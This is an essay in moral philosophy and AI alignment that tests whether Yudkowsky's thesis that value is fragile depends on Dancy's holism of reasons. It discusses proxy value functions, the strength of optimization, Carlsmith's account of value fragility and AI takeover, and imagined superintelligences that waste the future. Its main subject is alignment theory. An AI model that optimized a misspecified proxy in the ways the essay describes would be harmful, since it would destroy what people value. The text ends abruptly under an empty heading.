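# Fragility of value compared with holism of reasons

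## The two claims and what it means for one to presuppose the other

Fragility of value is the claim that leaving out any one of certain dimensions of human value makes the outcome almost worthless, even if an agent optimizes the world for all the rest. A dimension is a quantity that affects the value of an outcome, such as happiness or novelty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, made the claim in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. Holism of reasons is a view in moral philosophy, and its best-known defender is the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy. It holds that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation may be no reason at all in another, or may even count against the act. The opposite view, atomism, holds that a fact that is a reason for or against an act in one case is a reason in the same direction in every case.

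Fragility can seem to presuppose either holism or atomism about reasons. If a happy future without novelty is worthless, then happiness seems to have lost its worth because its surroundings changed, which sounds like holism. But anyone who talks of removing one dimension and keeping the others seems to treat value as a set of separable parts, which sounds more like atomism. So a reader who rejects holism may wonder whether they must reject fragility too, while a reader who accepts holism may think that fragility rests on a crude picture of value.

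### The mind without boredom

Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing again and again. The mind finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, as far into the universe as it can reach. Nothing is wrong with the experience itself, and a person might be glad to have it once. According to Yudkowsky, the mind repeats it because an agent that doesn't value novelty for its own sake explores only as long as exploring is useful, then sticks with the best thing it has found.

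A value function assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is. A proxy is a value function that an agent optimizes in place of the true one. In the boredom case, the true function includes novelty, and the proxy is the same function without it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, use "proxy" a little more narrowly, for a function that has passed some test of similarity to the human one, but the idea is the same.

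Optimizing means making high-scoring outcomes more likely. Cross and colleagues measure the strength of optimization with a number *k*. At *k* = 0, the probabilities of outcomes stay the same. As *k* rises, the expected score on the agent's own function never falls, and as *k* grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to outcomes with scores close to the maximum. The Boltzmann optimizer is one rule that behaves this way. It multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by *e* raised to the power *k* times its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

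Their railway example gives a feel for what *k* does. An agent controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching. If both trains go straight, the human value is 0.9. If only one turns, the value is 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which. If both turn, they crash, and the value is 0. The agent's function agrees with the human one on every outcome except the crash, to which it gives a score of 1. Suppose that all four outcomes start out equally likely, so that expected human value is 0.5. Under the Boltzmann rule it slips to about 0.49 at *k* = 1, then to 0.26 at *k* = 10, and at *k* = 50 it is below 0.01. The disagreement between the two functions is the same throughout, and only the strength of optimization changes. (The fault here is a wrong score for one outcome. The boredom mind has a missing dimension instead, but the effect of *k* is of the same kind.)

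### The borrowed book

A reason, as the term is used here, is a fact that counts for or against doing something. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, introduces the idea with Andy, who is choosing between two apartments. Andy lists the pros and cons of each, decides how much weight each item has, and sees where the balance lies. Each item has a weight and a valence, which is positive if the item counts for the apartment and negative if it counts against it. No single item has to settle the matter, and Andy does not have to put numbers on the weights or decide by adding and subtracting.

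Some moral theories do assign numerical weights to reasons. Berker describes a version of utilitarianism on which every reason has a fixed valence. The fact that an act would give someone pleasure is always a reason for it, and the fact that it would give someone pain is always a reason against it. The weights are proportional to the amounts of pleasure and pain, and they add up, so the right act is the one with the highest total.

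Dancy rejects both halves of that picture. His holism, as Berker quotes it, holds that what is a reason in one situation may change or lose its valence in another, and that reasons do not necessarily combine by addition. From here on, "holism" refers only to the claim about valence. Dancy's example of a lost valence is a borrowed book, which Berker's seminar handout *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013) traces to Dancy's *Moral Reasons*. Suppose Anna has borrowed a book from Ben. Normally that gives her a reason to return it to him. But if Ben stole the book from a library, then on Dancy's view, having borrowed it from him gives her no reason at all to return it to him.

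The words "no reason at all" matter because a reason can be outweighed without disappearing. Suppose instead that the book does belong to Ben, and that Anna is on her way to return it when she comes across someone who needs a lift to hospital. She should drive to the hospital, but her reason to return the book is still there, though outweighed, and she may owe Ben an apology for the delay. An atomist can accept that case, but not one in which a change of circumstances removes a reason or makes it count the other way. Berker reports the particularists' example of a reason that counts the other way, in which someone tortures a cat for fun. (Particularists, of whom Dancy is one, hold that moral thought does not depend on a supply of true general principles.) Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but they say the torturer's pleasure counts against this one.

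An atomist can reply that Dancy's description of the book case gives only part of the reason, and that the whole reason is "Anna borrowed from Ben a book that Ben rightfully owns". That longer fact does not obtain when the book is stolen, so nothing has changed its valence. Berker's handout treats this as the reply that most of the dispute depends on. Dancy answers it for the parallel case of a promise made under duress, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. He says that some facts allow another fact to be a reason without counting in favour of anything themselves. That a promise was free of duress is no extra point in favour of keeping it. Similarly, Ben's ownership allows the borrowing to count as a reason but is not part of that reason. Whether the book case supports holism can therefore depend on where one draws the boundary of a feature, and the same difficulty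 arises for dimensions of value.

### Adding and interacting

Suppose a value function has two dimensions, happiness and novelty, and some change raises happiness from 4 to 6. How much this improves the outcome depends on the rule that combines the two dimensions and, under some rules, also on how much novelty there already is.

| Novelty | Gain if value = happiness + novelty | Gain if value = happiness × novelty | Gain if value = happiness × (novelty − 1) |
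|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| 5 | +2 | +10 | +8 |

Under the adding rule, the extra happiness is worth 2 whatever the level of novelty. The dimensions need not count equally for this to hold. In Cross and colleagues' example, 2*a* + *b*, each unit of *a* adds 2 and each unit of *b* adds 1, whatever the levels of *a* and *b*. Under the two other rules the dimensions interact, so the worth of more happiness depends on the amount of novelty.

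The two interacting rules differ in whether more happiness can make an outcome worse. Under multiplication, more happiness makes the outcome better by varying amounts whenever novelty is above zero, and makes no difference when novelty is exactly zero. Under the rule in the last column, the direction of its contribution can change, so that more happiness makes a world without novelty worse. That rule is artificial, but it has the same structure as the case of the cat. Showing that two dimensions interact is not enough to show that holism is true, because dimensions can interact without a change of valence.

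Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay on how hard a near-best future would be to reach, includes a model in which the goodness of a future is the product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In this model, a future of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because they lack diversity. If a future is scored from 0 to 1 on five factors, and gets 0.9 on four of them and 0.05 on the other, its average score is 0.73 but the product is only about 0.03.

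### The gap between the claims

Fragility concerns the value of whole futures, while holism concerns what counts for or against a particular act. Holism doesn't involve an optimizer, since Anna's reason to return the book disappears whether or not anyone is maximizing anything. Fragility compares what happens when an agent optimizes the true value function with what happens when it optimizes a version with a piece missing. The true function is the same in both cases, and fragility doesn't compare one feature across different situations.

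So neither claim directly implies the other. A person could think, with Dancy, that a promise made under duress gives no reason to keep it, and also think that the value of a future is simply its happiness plus its novelty. These views are consistent, because the view about promises is not about how good futures are. To connect the two subjects, one has to add a principle that links reasons to values. A simple one would be that the fact that an act raises some dimension counts in favour of the act when raising it makes the outcome better, and against the act when it makes the outcome worse. Given that principle, one can read valences directly off the table. Dancy also accepts some link, and in *Are there organic unities?* (2003) he appeals to an essential connection between values and reasons when he argues that even a thing's intrinsic value can vary with its context. A reader who doubts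 any such connection already has grounds for thinking that fragility and holism have little to do with each other.

### A test for dependence

Fragility presupposes holism only if fragility cannot hold where holism is false. One coherent case of fragility without holism would refute this, and the same test applies to whether fragility presupposes atomism. Showing that fragility does presuppose either one requires an argument that covers every possible case, and failing to think of a counterexample is not enough. Since holism and atomism cannot both be true, fragility cannot presuppose both unless it is incoherent.

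To be coherent, a case has to specify, without contradiction, a true value function, a proxy that lacks one of its dimensions, and a range of outcomes from which the agent can choose. It does not have to describe actual human values or be possible in the strongest philosophical sense. Many philosophers think that basic moral truths hold necessarily if they hold at all. If holism were such a truth, there would be no possible situation in which it was false, and every claim would presuppose it in an uninformative sense. The useful question is whether someone who denies holism can accept fragility without contradicting themselves.

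A view on which some reasons change valence and others do not falls between atomism and the most sweeping form of holism. Dancy has conceded, as Berker notes, that a few privileged reasons may keep their valence everywhere, probably including the deliberate infliction of undeserved pain. The safest counterexample to the claim that fragility depends on holism is therefore one in which every relevant feature keeps its valence. A counterexample to the claim that fragility depends on atomism needs only one relevant feature that changes valence.

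Philosophers have already used this kind of test on holism. Particularists have often argued from holism to the conclusion that morality has no principles. Their critics reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), that reasons might change valence in a regular way that a principle could capture. On one reading of Kant, for instance, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour whenever the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise. This principle is holistic, so holism does not entail that there are no principles. Dancy responded that if holism is true, any principles that did exist would be "cosmic accidents". This amounts to a different claim, that holism makes principles surprising, which could be true even though the two are consistent. Similarly,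 holism could make fragility more or less likely without either requiring the other.

An argument for the fragility of value may presuppose something that the claim itself does not. Suppose someone argues that value is fragile because its dimensions multiply, so that a zero on one makes the total zero. This argument requires the dimensions to interact. If they don't multiply, the argument fails, but value may still be fragile for some other reason. Yudkowsky's own essay relies on a large body of earlier writing, and finding an assumption about reasons in that writing would not show that fragility depends on it.

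We first state the two claims exactly, then test fragility with fixed contributions and then with interacting ones. Next, we ask the converse question, whether context-dependence alone is enough to make value fragile, and check how the features were divided up. We end with what the answer changes for people who try to write down human values or teach them.

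## Stating the fragility claim exactly

The boredom case illustrates a wider thesis. Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goal system that shapes it has "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to revise their morals.) He accepts that a good future need not look human, and he gladly imagines a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't follow. But he thinks such a galaxy will come about only if values descended from ours guide the future toward it.

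If the thesis is right, an agent that wanted only paperclips would waste the future, and so would many agents that share nearly all of our values. The fragility claim is about the second kind of agent, and the essay gives three examples of it.

### Three near misses

Besides the mind without boredom, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that wants the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether those feelings are about anything real. It feels as if it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. He compares it to an experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives its user any experience they like. Yudkowsky says the future would have been good if the mind had pursued the feelings together with their objects. In his remaining case, the converse, an agent values everything that people value except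 subjective experience, so it makes genuine discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether such an agent is possible.

The mind without boredom is the best of the three cases for testing the claim, because it keeps its happiness and whatever else fits inside one superb experience. Yudkowsky points out that the mind in its own experience machine also leads a repetitive existence, because the novelty it feels is an illusion. So the agent's goals lack one dimension, but the resulting world lacks at least two. The case without subjective experience loses happiness as well, since nobody can be happy without feeling anything.

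Yudkowsky also limits his claim. "Not every single blow will shatter all value", he writes, though more than one possible blow would. To refute him, a critic would have to show that at most one dimension is critical. Finding a value we could lose with little harm, perhaps a taste for salt, would not be enough. But three examples don't establish what share of the dimensions are critical. The wider thesis also requires a reason to expect that a goal system without detailed inheritance would miss at least one critical dimension.

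Each case assumes that leaving a dimension of value out of the agent's goals would remove it from the world, and that its absence would make the world nearly worthless. The first assumption is false if the agent produces the dimension anyway, as a by-product of pursuing something it does want. The second is false if people care about the dimension less than Yudkowsky supposes. Critics of the boredom case have attacked both assumptions.

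### RUIN, SHORTFALL and NARROW TARGET

People use the word "fragility" for at least three different claims.

- **RUIN:** for more than one dimension, an agent that leaves it out and strongly optimizes for the rest produces an outcome worth almost nothing.
- **SHORTFALL:** an agent that optimizes an incomplete proxy ends below the best outcome it could have reached or, in a stronger form, below where it started.
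- **NARROW TARGET:** few of the futures that could happen come near the best one.

RUIN is the claim in Yudkowsky's essay. To see how far it is from SHORTFALL, suppose extinction is worth 0, the present state of the world is worth 6, and the best reachable future is worth 10. A proxy that takes the world to 9 causes a shortfall most people would gladly accept. A proxy that takes it to 5 makes things worse than they are now but still leaves half of the achievable value. Only a proxy that takes the world to something like 0.1 produces the result RUIN describes. A proof that incomplete proxies end below the optimum is therefore weak evidence for RUIN.

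Cross and colleagues' definition covers the whole range. They pick a level of human value, η, below the best, and call a proxy η-catastrophic if expected human value ends up at or below η as optimizing power grows without limit, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimizing rule the agent follows. Setting η just under the best gives the mild form of SHORTFALL, and setting it just above the value of an empty future gives something close to RUIN. The definition is demanding, because a proxy that is disastrous under some optimizing rules and harmless under others doesn't qualify.

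NARROW TARGET involves no proxy. Forethought's version concerns the chance of a future worth more than half as much as the best one, given that humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes. In the essay, a moral view is "fussy" if such a future is very unlikely on that view, with a chance below 1%, say.

RUIN can be true where NARROW TARGET is false. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, and 998 of them are nearly as good as the best. In the other two, people are slightly happier, but in the first nothing new ever happens, and in the second their friendships and discoveries are illusions. Both of these futures are almost worthless. An agent that cares about everything except novelty will pick the first, and an agent that cares about everything except contact with reality will pick the second. Although 998 of the 1,000 futures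 would hit the target, both agents miss it because each searches for the future that scores highest by its own values.

The reverse can happen too. If total happiness is all that matters, value has only one dimension, so an agent can't leave one out and optimize the rest. Yet Forethought points out that on views of this kind, where value grows in proportion to resources, even an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. The target can also be narrow for reasons unrelated to size. On one view that caps the value of good things and counts bad things separately, a civilization spread over 10²² stars could lose more than half of the achievable value if one part in 10²² of it were bad.

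### Complexity is a separate matter

Yudkowsky says that value is both complicated and fragile, and readers often treat these as the same claim. Complexity is the claim that human values have no short description, whereas the three claims above are about what happens to the world.

A value function can be very simple and still satisfy RUIN. Let the value of an outcome be its happiness or its novelty, whichever is lower, and let an agent divide ten units of effort between them. The best split is five and five, for a value of 5. An agent that ignores either one puts all ten units into the other and gets 0. If it started from three and three, it also ends below where it began, so both forms of SHORTFALL hold as well. The total-happiness view is just as simple, and it makes the target narrow.

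Values can also be complex without being fragile. Suppose someone objects to a million wallpaper patterns, chosen at random, and is equally content with every future that contains none of them. A full description of this person's values must list every pattern. But the patterns are so intricate that hardly any future would contain one unless somebody made it on purpose. Nearly every future is therefore perfect by this person's standards, and an agent that pursued these values but left one pattern off the list would have no reason to produce it.

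The length of a mistake is no better a guide to its effect. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a value function. This is about the smallest possible change to a specification, yet optimizing the result produces the worst possible outcome. The note adds that small changes usually have small effects. If an agent minimizes a smooth, bowl-shaped measure of how bad things are, shifting the bowl slightly moves its lowest point only slightly.

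### A scale for "almost nothing"

Calling a future worth almost nothing compares it with something else, and the result depends on where the scale has its zero. Suppose a value function gives extinction 0, the endless loop 1 and the best future 100. The loop is worth 1% of the best future. Now add 900 to every number. The loop scores 901 out of 1,000, or about 90%, but the ranking of the futures and every choice between gambles stay the same. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C does not mean an absence of heat.

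In *No Easy Eutopia*, written for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill assign extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Any other future *F* has value *p* if a guarantee of *F* is exactly as good as a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise, since the gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future near-best if its value is above 0.9.

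This makes explicit what believing RUIN commits someone to. Someone who gives the endless loop a value of 0.01 has to accept that a gamble with a 2% chance of the best feasible future and a 98% chance of extinction is better than the certainty of the loop. They don't have to think that anyone should take the gamble. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note, a person can hope for an outcome and still think it wrong to run large risks on other people's behalf.

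The method assumes that every pair of futures is comparable, which some reasonable moral views deny. But it assumes nothing about how happiness, novelty and the rest combine within a future. The numbers could come from a sum, a product, or a rule under which happiness sometimes makes things worse. Using the scale therefore doesn't commit anyone to holism or atomism.

Yudkowsky has in mind something worse than a low score against the best feasible future, however. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best as barren, since our own world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free. In one illustration, it scores 0.8 on a view that caps value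 and 0.0001 on a view that doesn't. Its loss would be a tragedy on either view, whereas Yudkowsky describes the ruined future as something "whose loss you wouldn't mourn". RUIN in his sense therefore requires a future to be worth close to nothing even compared with something as modest as the common-sense utopia.

The choice of zero matters as well. In one of their models, Cross and colleagues set 0 at the worst imaginable outcome. A lifeless universe might score well above 0 on that scale, because a universe full of torture would be worse. They call a proxy catastrophic without qualification when it drives human value down to the lowest level of any possible outcome, which can be far worse than an outcome with no value.

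### Carlsmith's version for any two agents

Yudkowsky measures the future by human values, while Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, restates fragility as a relation between any two agents. In this version, if the values of agents A and B differ slightly even after each has thought them through, and A optimizes the future very intensely, then by default the result will be quite low in value by B's standards. A and B may care about all the same things and differ only in how they weigh them. Cross and colleagues give an example in which an agent running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals it serves and the satisfaction of its customers, but ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

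In another 2024 essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith sets out the best general argument he has found for this. In familiar situations, A's values and B's values may recommend much the same things. Extreme optimization searches a far larger space of outcomes, where this correlation can break down. If it does, B learns nothing about an outcome from the fact that it is A's favourite. B should then expect it to be about as good as an outcome picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is dull. Carlsmith calls this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. He doesn't think the argument is airtight, because nobody has said in enough detail when and why the correlation breaks down.

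It also fits the boredom case badly. The looping mind's future is full of happiness, so it is nothing like a random arrangement of matter. If that future is nearly worthless, the reason must be how much novelty matters.

Much depends on what "slightly" means. Suppose A and B score every outcome from 0 to 1, and their scores never differ by more than 0.01. A then scores B's favourite outcome within 0.01 of B's score for it, and scores its own favourite at least as high. Since B's score for A's favourite is also within 0.01 of A's, B scores it at most 0.02 below the best, however hard A optimizes. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal companion to the paper by Cross and colleagues, acknowledges that a condition of this kind rules out the worst proxies, but questions whether anyone could guarantee it in practice, because one small local error is enough to break it.

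If "slightly" instead means that A and B disagree on only a small share of outcomes, the guarantee no longer holds. In a model with continuous outcomes, Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists however small that share is. They take the human value function and add a thin spike at the worst outcome, so that the agent ranks that outcome first. They call this proxy unnatural and say that their result doesn't show how likely such proxies are to arise. The mind without boredom is close to us if one counts the dimensions we share, but its valuation of an endless loop is nearly opposite to ours.

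Carlsmith thinks it is important to the argument that optimization be somewhat extreme, at least when the values being compared are fairly similar. Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism ranks them by welfare per person. Followers of the two views will mostly agree about curing a disease, but they will disagree when someone can create new people without limit. Paperclips are a poor example of a slight difference in values, because they are so different from human values that even mild optimization for one does little for the other.

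He also gives exceptions. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be fully satisfied with a world run by an agent that wants as many as possible. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would find little wrong with a universe of rocks. And if A places some value on how well things go by B's standards, optimizing for A's values may also promote B's.

The extremal Goodhart argument applies to human minds as well as artificial ones. Carlsmith asks what stops classical utilitarians from splitting into factions with slightly different conceptions of the best pleasure, each regarding the others' ideal universe as a waste. This makes him wary of quick claims about fragility, and he thinks that a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer. RUIN does not have this consequence in general, because it concerns values that leave out a dimension,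 and two people who both value novelty, one slightly more than the other, have not left one out.

### Whether boredom is only a means

The most common objection to the boredom case concerns the step from the agent's goals to the world. It holds that a capable mind would surely keep some dislike of repetition, whatever its other goals, because exploring helps almost any agent find better ways of getting what it wants. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in 2009, and the fullest reply is in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

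Their reply separates exploring as a means from wanting novelty for its own sake. An agent can estimate how useful new information is likely to be and look for it whenever the estimate justifies the effort, without enjoying the search. Suppose an agent has 1,000 pulls on ten levers, each with a fixed reward. It tries each lever once and then pulls the best one 990 times, so exploring takes up 1% of its pulls. With a million pulls, that share falls to 0.001%, so a longer future contains proportionally less that is new.

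Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, never the same one twice. When further improvements become negligible, it turns the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats only that kind until the end of time. It knows a human would be bored, but it has no reason to change itself, because a taste for variety would leave it with less of the cheesecake it likes best. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim every AI would work this way, and they allow that language models might end up valuing some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did.

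Competition makes the objection harder to answer. If rivals keep changing the world, the strategy that worked best yesterday may fail today, and an agent that stops exploring loses. The cheesecake eater can stop exploring only because nobody is left to threaten it. This is a real restriction on the boredom case, which then applies only to agents with no serious rivals, though these include the kind Yudkowsky was worried about. Competition would also direct novelty toward whatever helps agents compete. A world of endlessly new weapons and defences might still contain very little of the novelty that people care about.

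Other critics accept that the future would be repetitive but deny that this makes it worthless. Carlsmith reports in *An even deeper atheism* that some of his friends endorse repeating the best experience over and over. They may change their minds on reflection, but he points out that nobody has shown that they would. Plenty of people are also happy to do the same work in the same way for decades, but this is weaker evidence, because their days still differ in countless small ways and few of them would choose to live one identical hour forever.

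The gamble puts the disagreement in definite terms. Offered the loop for certain, or a 2% chance of the best feasible future and a 98% chance of extinction, Carlsmith's friends would presumably prefer the loop, and they may value it at 0.5 or more. Someone on Yudkowsky's side might think, with *Replication Ethics* (2017), that identical lives have no independent value. If the same goes for identical experiences, an eternity of replays is worth no more than the experience was worth once, which is more than zero but tiny beside a whole future. (What counts as a replay is a further problem.)

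That disagreement is about what is good, so nothing about exploration or the design of minds will settle it. Someone who sides with Carlsmith's friends has to give up the boredom case. They can still accept RUIN if they think at least two other dimensions are critical, most obviously contact with reality and subjective experience. They can also agree that a value function on which novelty is critical is coherent, even though it isn't their own, and the test for dependence on holism or atomism requires only coherence.

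## Stating holism exactly, for reasons and for value

Dancy states holism most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), where he says that a feature can give a reason in one case and yet be "no reason at all, or an opposite reason, in another". Atomism, the view he opposes, allows no such change. Lacewing, reviewing the book, calls Dancy's holism a very strong form of the view and says that the words "or an opposite reason" have caused a lot of fuss.

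Holism contradicts atomism even without those words. If a feature counts in favour of an act in one case and is no reason at all in another, its valence has already changed. In one of Dancy's examples, which Berker lists in *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons*, every right action causes Satan pain. The fact that an act would cause someone pain normally counts against it, but Dancy thinks that Satan's pain is no reason against doing what is right, though he doesn't say that it is a reason in favour.

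A utilitarian will probably reply that Satan's pain does count, but that the good done by right actions outweighs it. If so, an act that does only a small good, such as picking up a stranger's dropped glove, would be wrong whenever it hurt Satan badly enough, whereas no amount of his pain could make the act wrong if that pain counts for nothing.

Dancy also gives examples of full reversal. An act's illegality normally counts against it, but in his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that it can count in favour of the act for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life. A reader who finds this unconvincing can still accept the case of Satan, and anyone who accepts either case must reject atomism.

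The point matters for value functions because people can easily confuse a contribution of zero with a very small one. Suppose value is happiness multiplied by novelty. If novelty is exactly zero, extra happiness adds nothing. On the simple principle linking reasons to improvements in an outcome, happiness is then no reason at all, and the case is holistic. If novelty is 0.001, each unit of happiness adds 0.001, so happiness still counts in favour and the case poses no problem for atomism. Fragility requires only that the ruined future be worth *almost* nothing.

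Holism is also a claim about what is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism and generalism, holism is the view that any consideration that is a reason in one case could count differently in another. Holism could be true even if some consideration had counted the same way on every occasion in history. So Dancy can use Satan as an example, and an atomist can't answer him by pointing out that Satan doesn't exist.

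### What each part of a promise does

To say that a reason depends on its context is vague, because a context can affect a reason in several ways. Dancy separates them with an example about a promise, which Vorobej (2012), in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, sets out as a short argument. Here it is with Anna and Ben as the characters:

1. Anna promised to help Ben move house.
2. Nobody forced her to promise.
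3. She is able to help.
4. She has no stronger reason to do something else.
5. So she ought to help.

On Dancy's view, only line 1 counts in favour of helping, and he calls it a favourer. Line 2 is false if Ben got the promise out of Anna by threatening her, and in that case she has no reason to keep it. Line 3 is false if she has broken her leg and can't lift anything. She then has no reason to help, since nobody can have a reason to do what they are unable to do. Lines 2 and 3 are therefore enablers, which allow the promise to be a reason without being reasons themselves. The threats and the broken leg are disablers, and Dancy says that the absence of an enabler always disables.

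Line 4 works differently, because the promise keeps its valence even if the line is false. If Anna's daughter falls ill on the day of the move and needs her, a stronger reason outweighs the promise, as in the case of the borrowed book and the lift to hospital. The daughter's illness is therefore not evidence for holism. Dancy calls line 4 an enabler too, but of a different kind, because it allows the promise to settle what Anna ought to do.

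Vorobej makes a small correction to Dancy's wording. Dancy says that the promise would be no reason *in the absence of* an enabler. But if line 3 is only deleted from the argument, the promise still supports the conclusion, because someone who knows only that Anna promised has some grounds for thinking that she ought to help. The promise fails as a reason only if line 3 is false.

Dancy illustrates two further roles with a woman who is in trouble. Her need for help is a reason to help her. That reason is stronger if nobody else is around, and weaker if the trouble is all her own fault. Neither fact is by itself a reason for or against helping her. Dancy calls the first fact an intensifier and the second an attenuator. Berker's handout adds "flippers", which turn what would have been a reason for an act into a reason against it.

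The table gives made-up weights for a reason under each kind of condition. The reason would otherwise have a weight of +10.

| Condition | New weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intensifier | +15 | Nobody else is around to help |
| Attenuator | +4 | The trouble is her own fault |
| Disabler | 0 | Ben got the promise by threats |
| Flipper | −10 | The pleasure comes from torturing a cat |

Atomists can accept the first two rows, because the reason still counts in the same direction. They could even accept an attenuator that reduced the weight to 0.0001. Only disablers and flippers make trouble for them. (Many atomists would deny that there are any, on the same grounds as in the case of the stolen book.)

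Vorobej thinks Dancy has more categories than he needs. He suggests that enablers, intensifiers and attenuators are all conditions that change how strongly something else supports a conclusion, unless they are themselves favourers. But he leaves in place the contrast that matters for holism, which is that the promise is still a reason when line 4 is false but not when line 2 or line 3 is false.

The broken leg and the threats also differ in how widely they apply. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, call the ability to act a "global" enabler, since every reason for action requires it, whereas freedom from duress is a "local" enabler that matters for promises and a few other things. An atomist can reasonably restrict the claim to cases in which the agent is able to do the act. Without that restriction, global enablers would refute atomism too easily, because every reason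 disappears when the agent can't act on it. Ability has no counterpart in a value function either, because it determines which futures an agent can bring about, not how good those futures would be.

### Weak and strong holism

In *Ethics without reasons?*, Crisp (2007) distinguishes two forms of holism, which differ on whether every reason must be capable of changing valence. Weak holism allows some reasons to be invariant, meaning that they have the same valence in every case, while strong holism allows none.

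Crisp takes Dancy to be a strong holist and argues that some principles are very hard to see as variable. One is that causing suffering to a non-rational being, such as an animal, always counts against an act. But Dancy concedes that a few reasons may keep their valence everywhere, which is compatible with weak holism. In a remark that Berker's handout quotes, Dancy says that any such reasons would be invariant because of their specific content, not because they are reasons. "Strong" is therefore an awkward label for his view. Lacewing uses the word because Dancy allows reasons to reverse, while Crisp uses it for the view that no reasons are invariant. Someone who held that pleasure sometimes counts against an act and that cruelty always does would be a strong holist in Lacewing's sense and a weak one in Crisp's.

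Some of Dancy's allies want the limit on holism to be explicit. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, hold that many reasons change valence, but that the fact that an act would cause someone undeserved harm always counts against it. They consider an apparent exception in which a man threatens to inflict undeserved harm on several people unless you inflict it on one. The fact that your act would cause undeserved harm now seems to be a reason to do it, because that is what he demands. McNaughton and Rawling answer that this fact counts in favour of the act as a means, but still counts against it in itself. If they are right that one fact can count both ways at once, a critic of invariance needs a case in which undeserved harm no longer counts against an act, even if it also counts in favour.

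Even weak holism can seem to give pain and the colour of someone's shoelaces the same standing, since it holds that almost any feature can be a reason in the right context and almost any reason can fail to be one in another. Dancy answers that some features are default reasons. Pain counts against an act unless something prevents it from doing so, so we need to explain only the cases where it doesn't count, whereas for shoelace colour we need to explain the cases where it does. He says much the same about value, describing some features as coming "switched on already".

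McKeever and Ridge doubt that this difference is deep. Suppose that pleasure is no reason when it is sadistic. We can say that pleasure is a default reason that sadism disables, or that it isn't a default reason because it needs an enabler, namely that it not be sadistic. They regard these as two ways of stating the same view. But whatever default reasons amount to, a holist who believes in them can agree that happiness is good. The ordinary conviction that happiness is good is therefore weak evidence for atomism.

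Another of Crisp's objections, which bears more directly on fragility, is that Dancy's examples are of non-ultimate reasons, which are reasons only because of something further. Borrowing a book from Ben plausibly matters only because of what Anna owes to its owner. When the book turns out to belong to a library, her debt is to the library, but the ultimate reason to give people back what is theirs hasn't changed. If all of Dancy's cases were like this, holism would have little to do with the dimensions that Yudkowsky has in mind, since his point about novelty is that people want it for its own sake. The relevant question would be whether context can change the worth of things that are good in themselves, which is a question about value.

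### From reasons to value

Intrinsic value is the value something has in itself, as opposed to its usefulness for getting something else. Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, defines two claims about it. Invariabilism says that a thing has the same intrinsic value in every context. Additivism says that the intrinsic value of a whole equals the sum of the intrinsic values of its parts, provided that the parts don't overlap. Value atomism combines the two claims, and value holism denies at least one of them.

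A future whose value is its happiness plus its novelty satisfies both claims, if one treats the happiness and the novelty as its parts.

Value holism is easier to accept than holism about reasons, because there are two ways to be a value holist. G. E. Moore, author of *Principia Ethica* (1903), rejected additivism but kept invariabilism. Dancy rejects invariabilism and, in a more limited way than Moore, additivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* calls Moore an atomist because he holds the values of the parts fixed, but he is a value holist on Fletcher's definitions, which we use here.

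Dancy holds that a thing's value is essentially linked to the reasons it gives people. So, he argues, if context can change those reasons, it can also change the thing's intrinsic value.

Even people who accept the link between values and reasons can dispute the argument. Brown (2007), in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, argues that this link, which Dancy endorses, favours invariabilism because invariabilism preserves it. Brown agrees with Dancy that value atomism is absurd, but thinks Moore's alternative is better than Dancy's.

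### Two ways to score a pleasure

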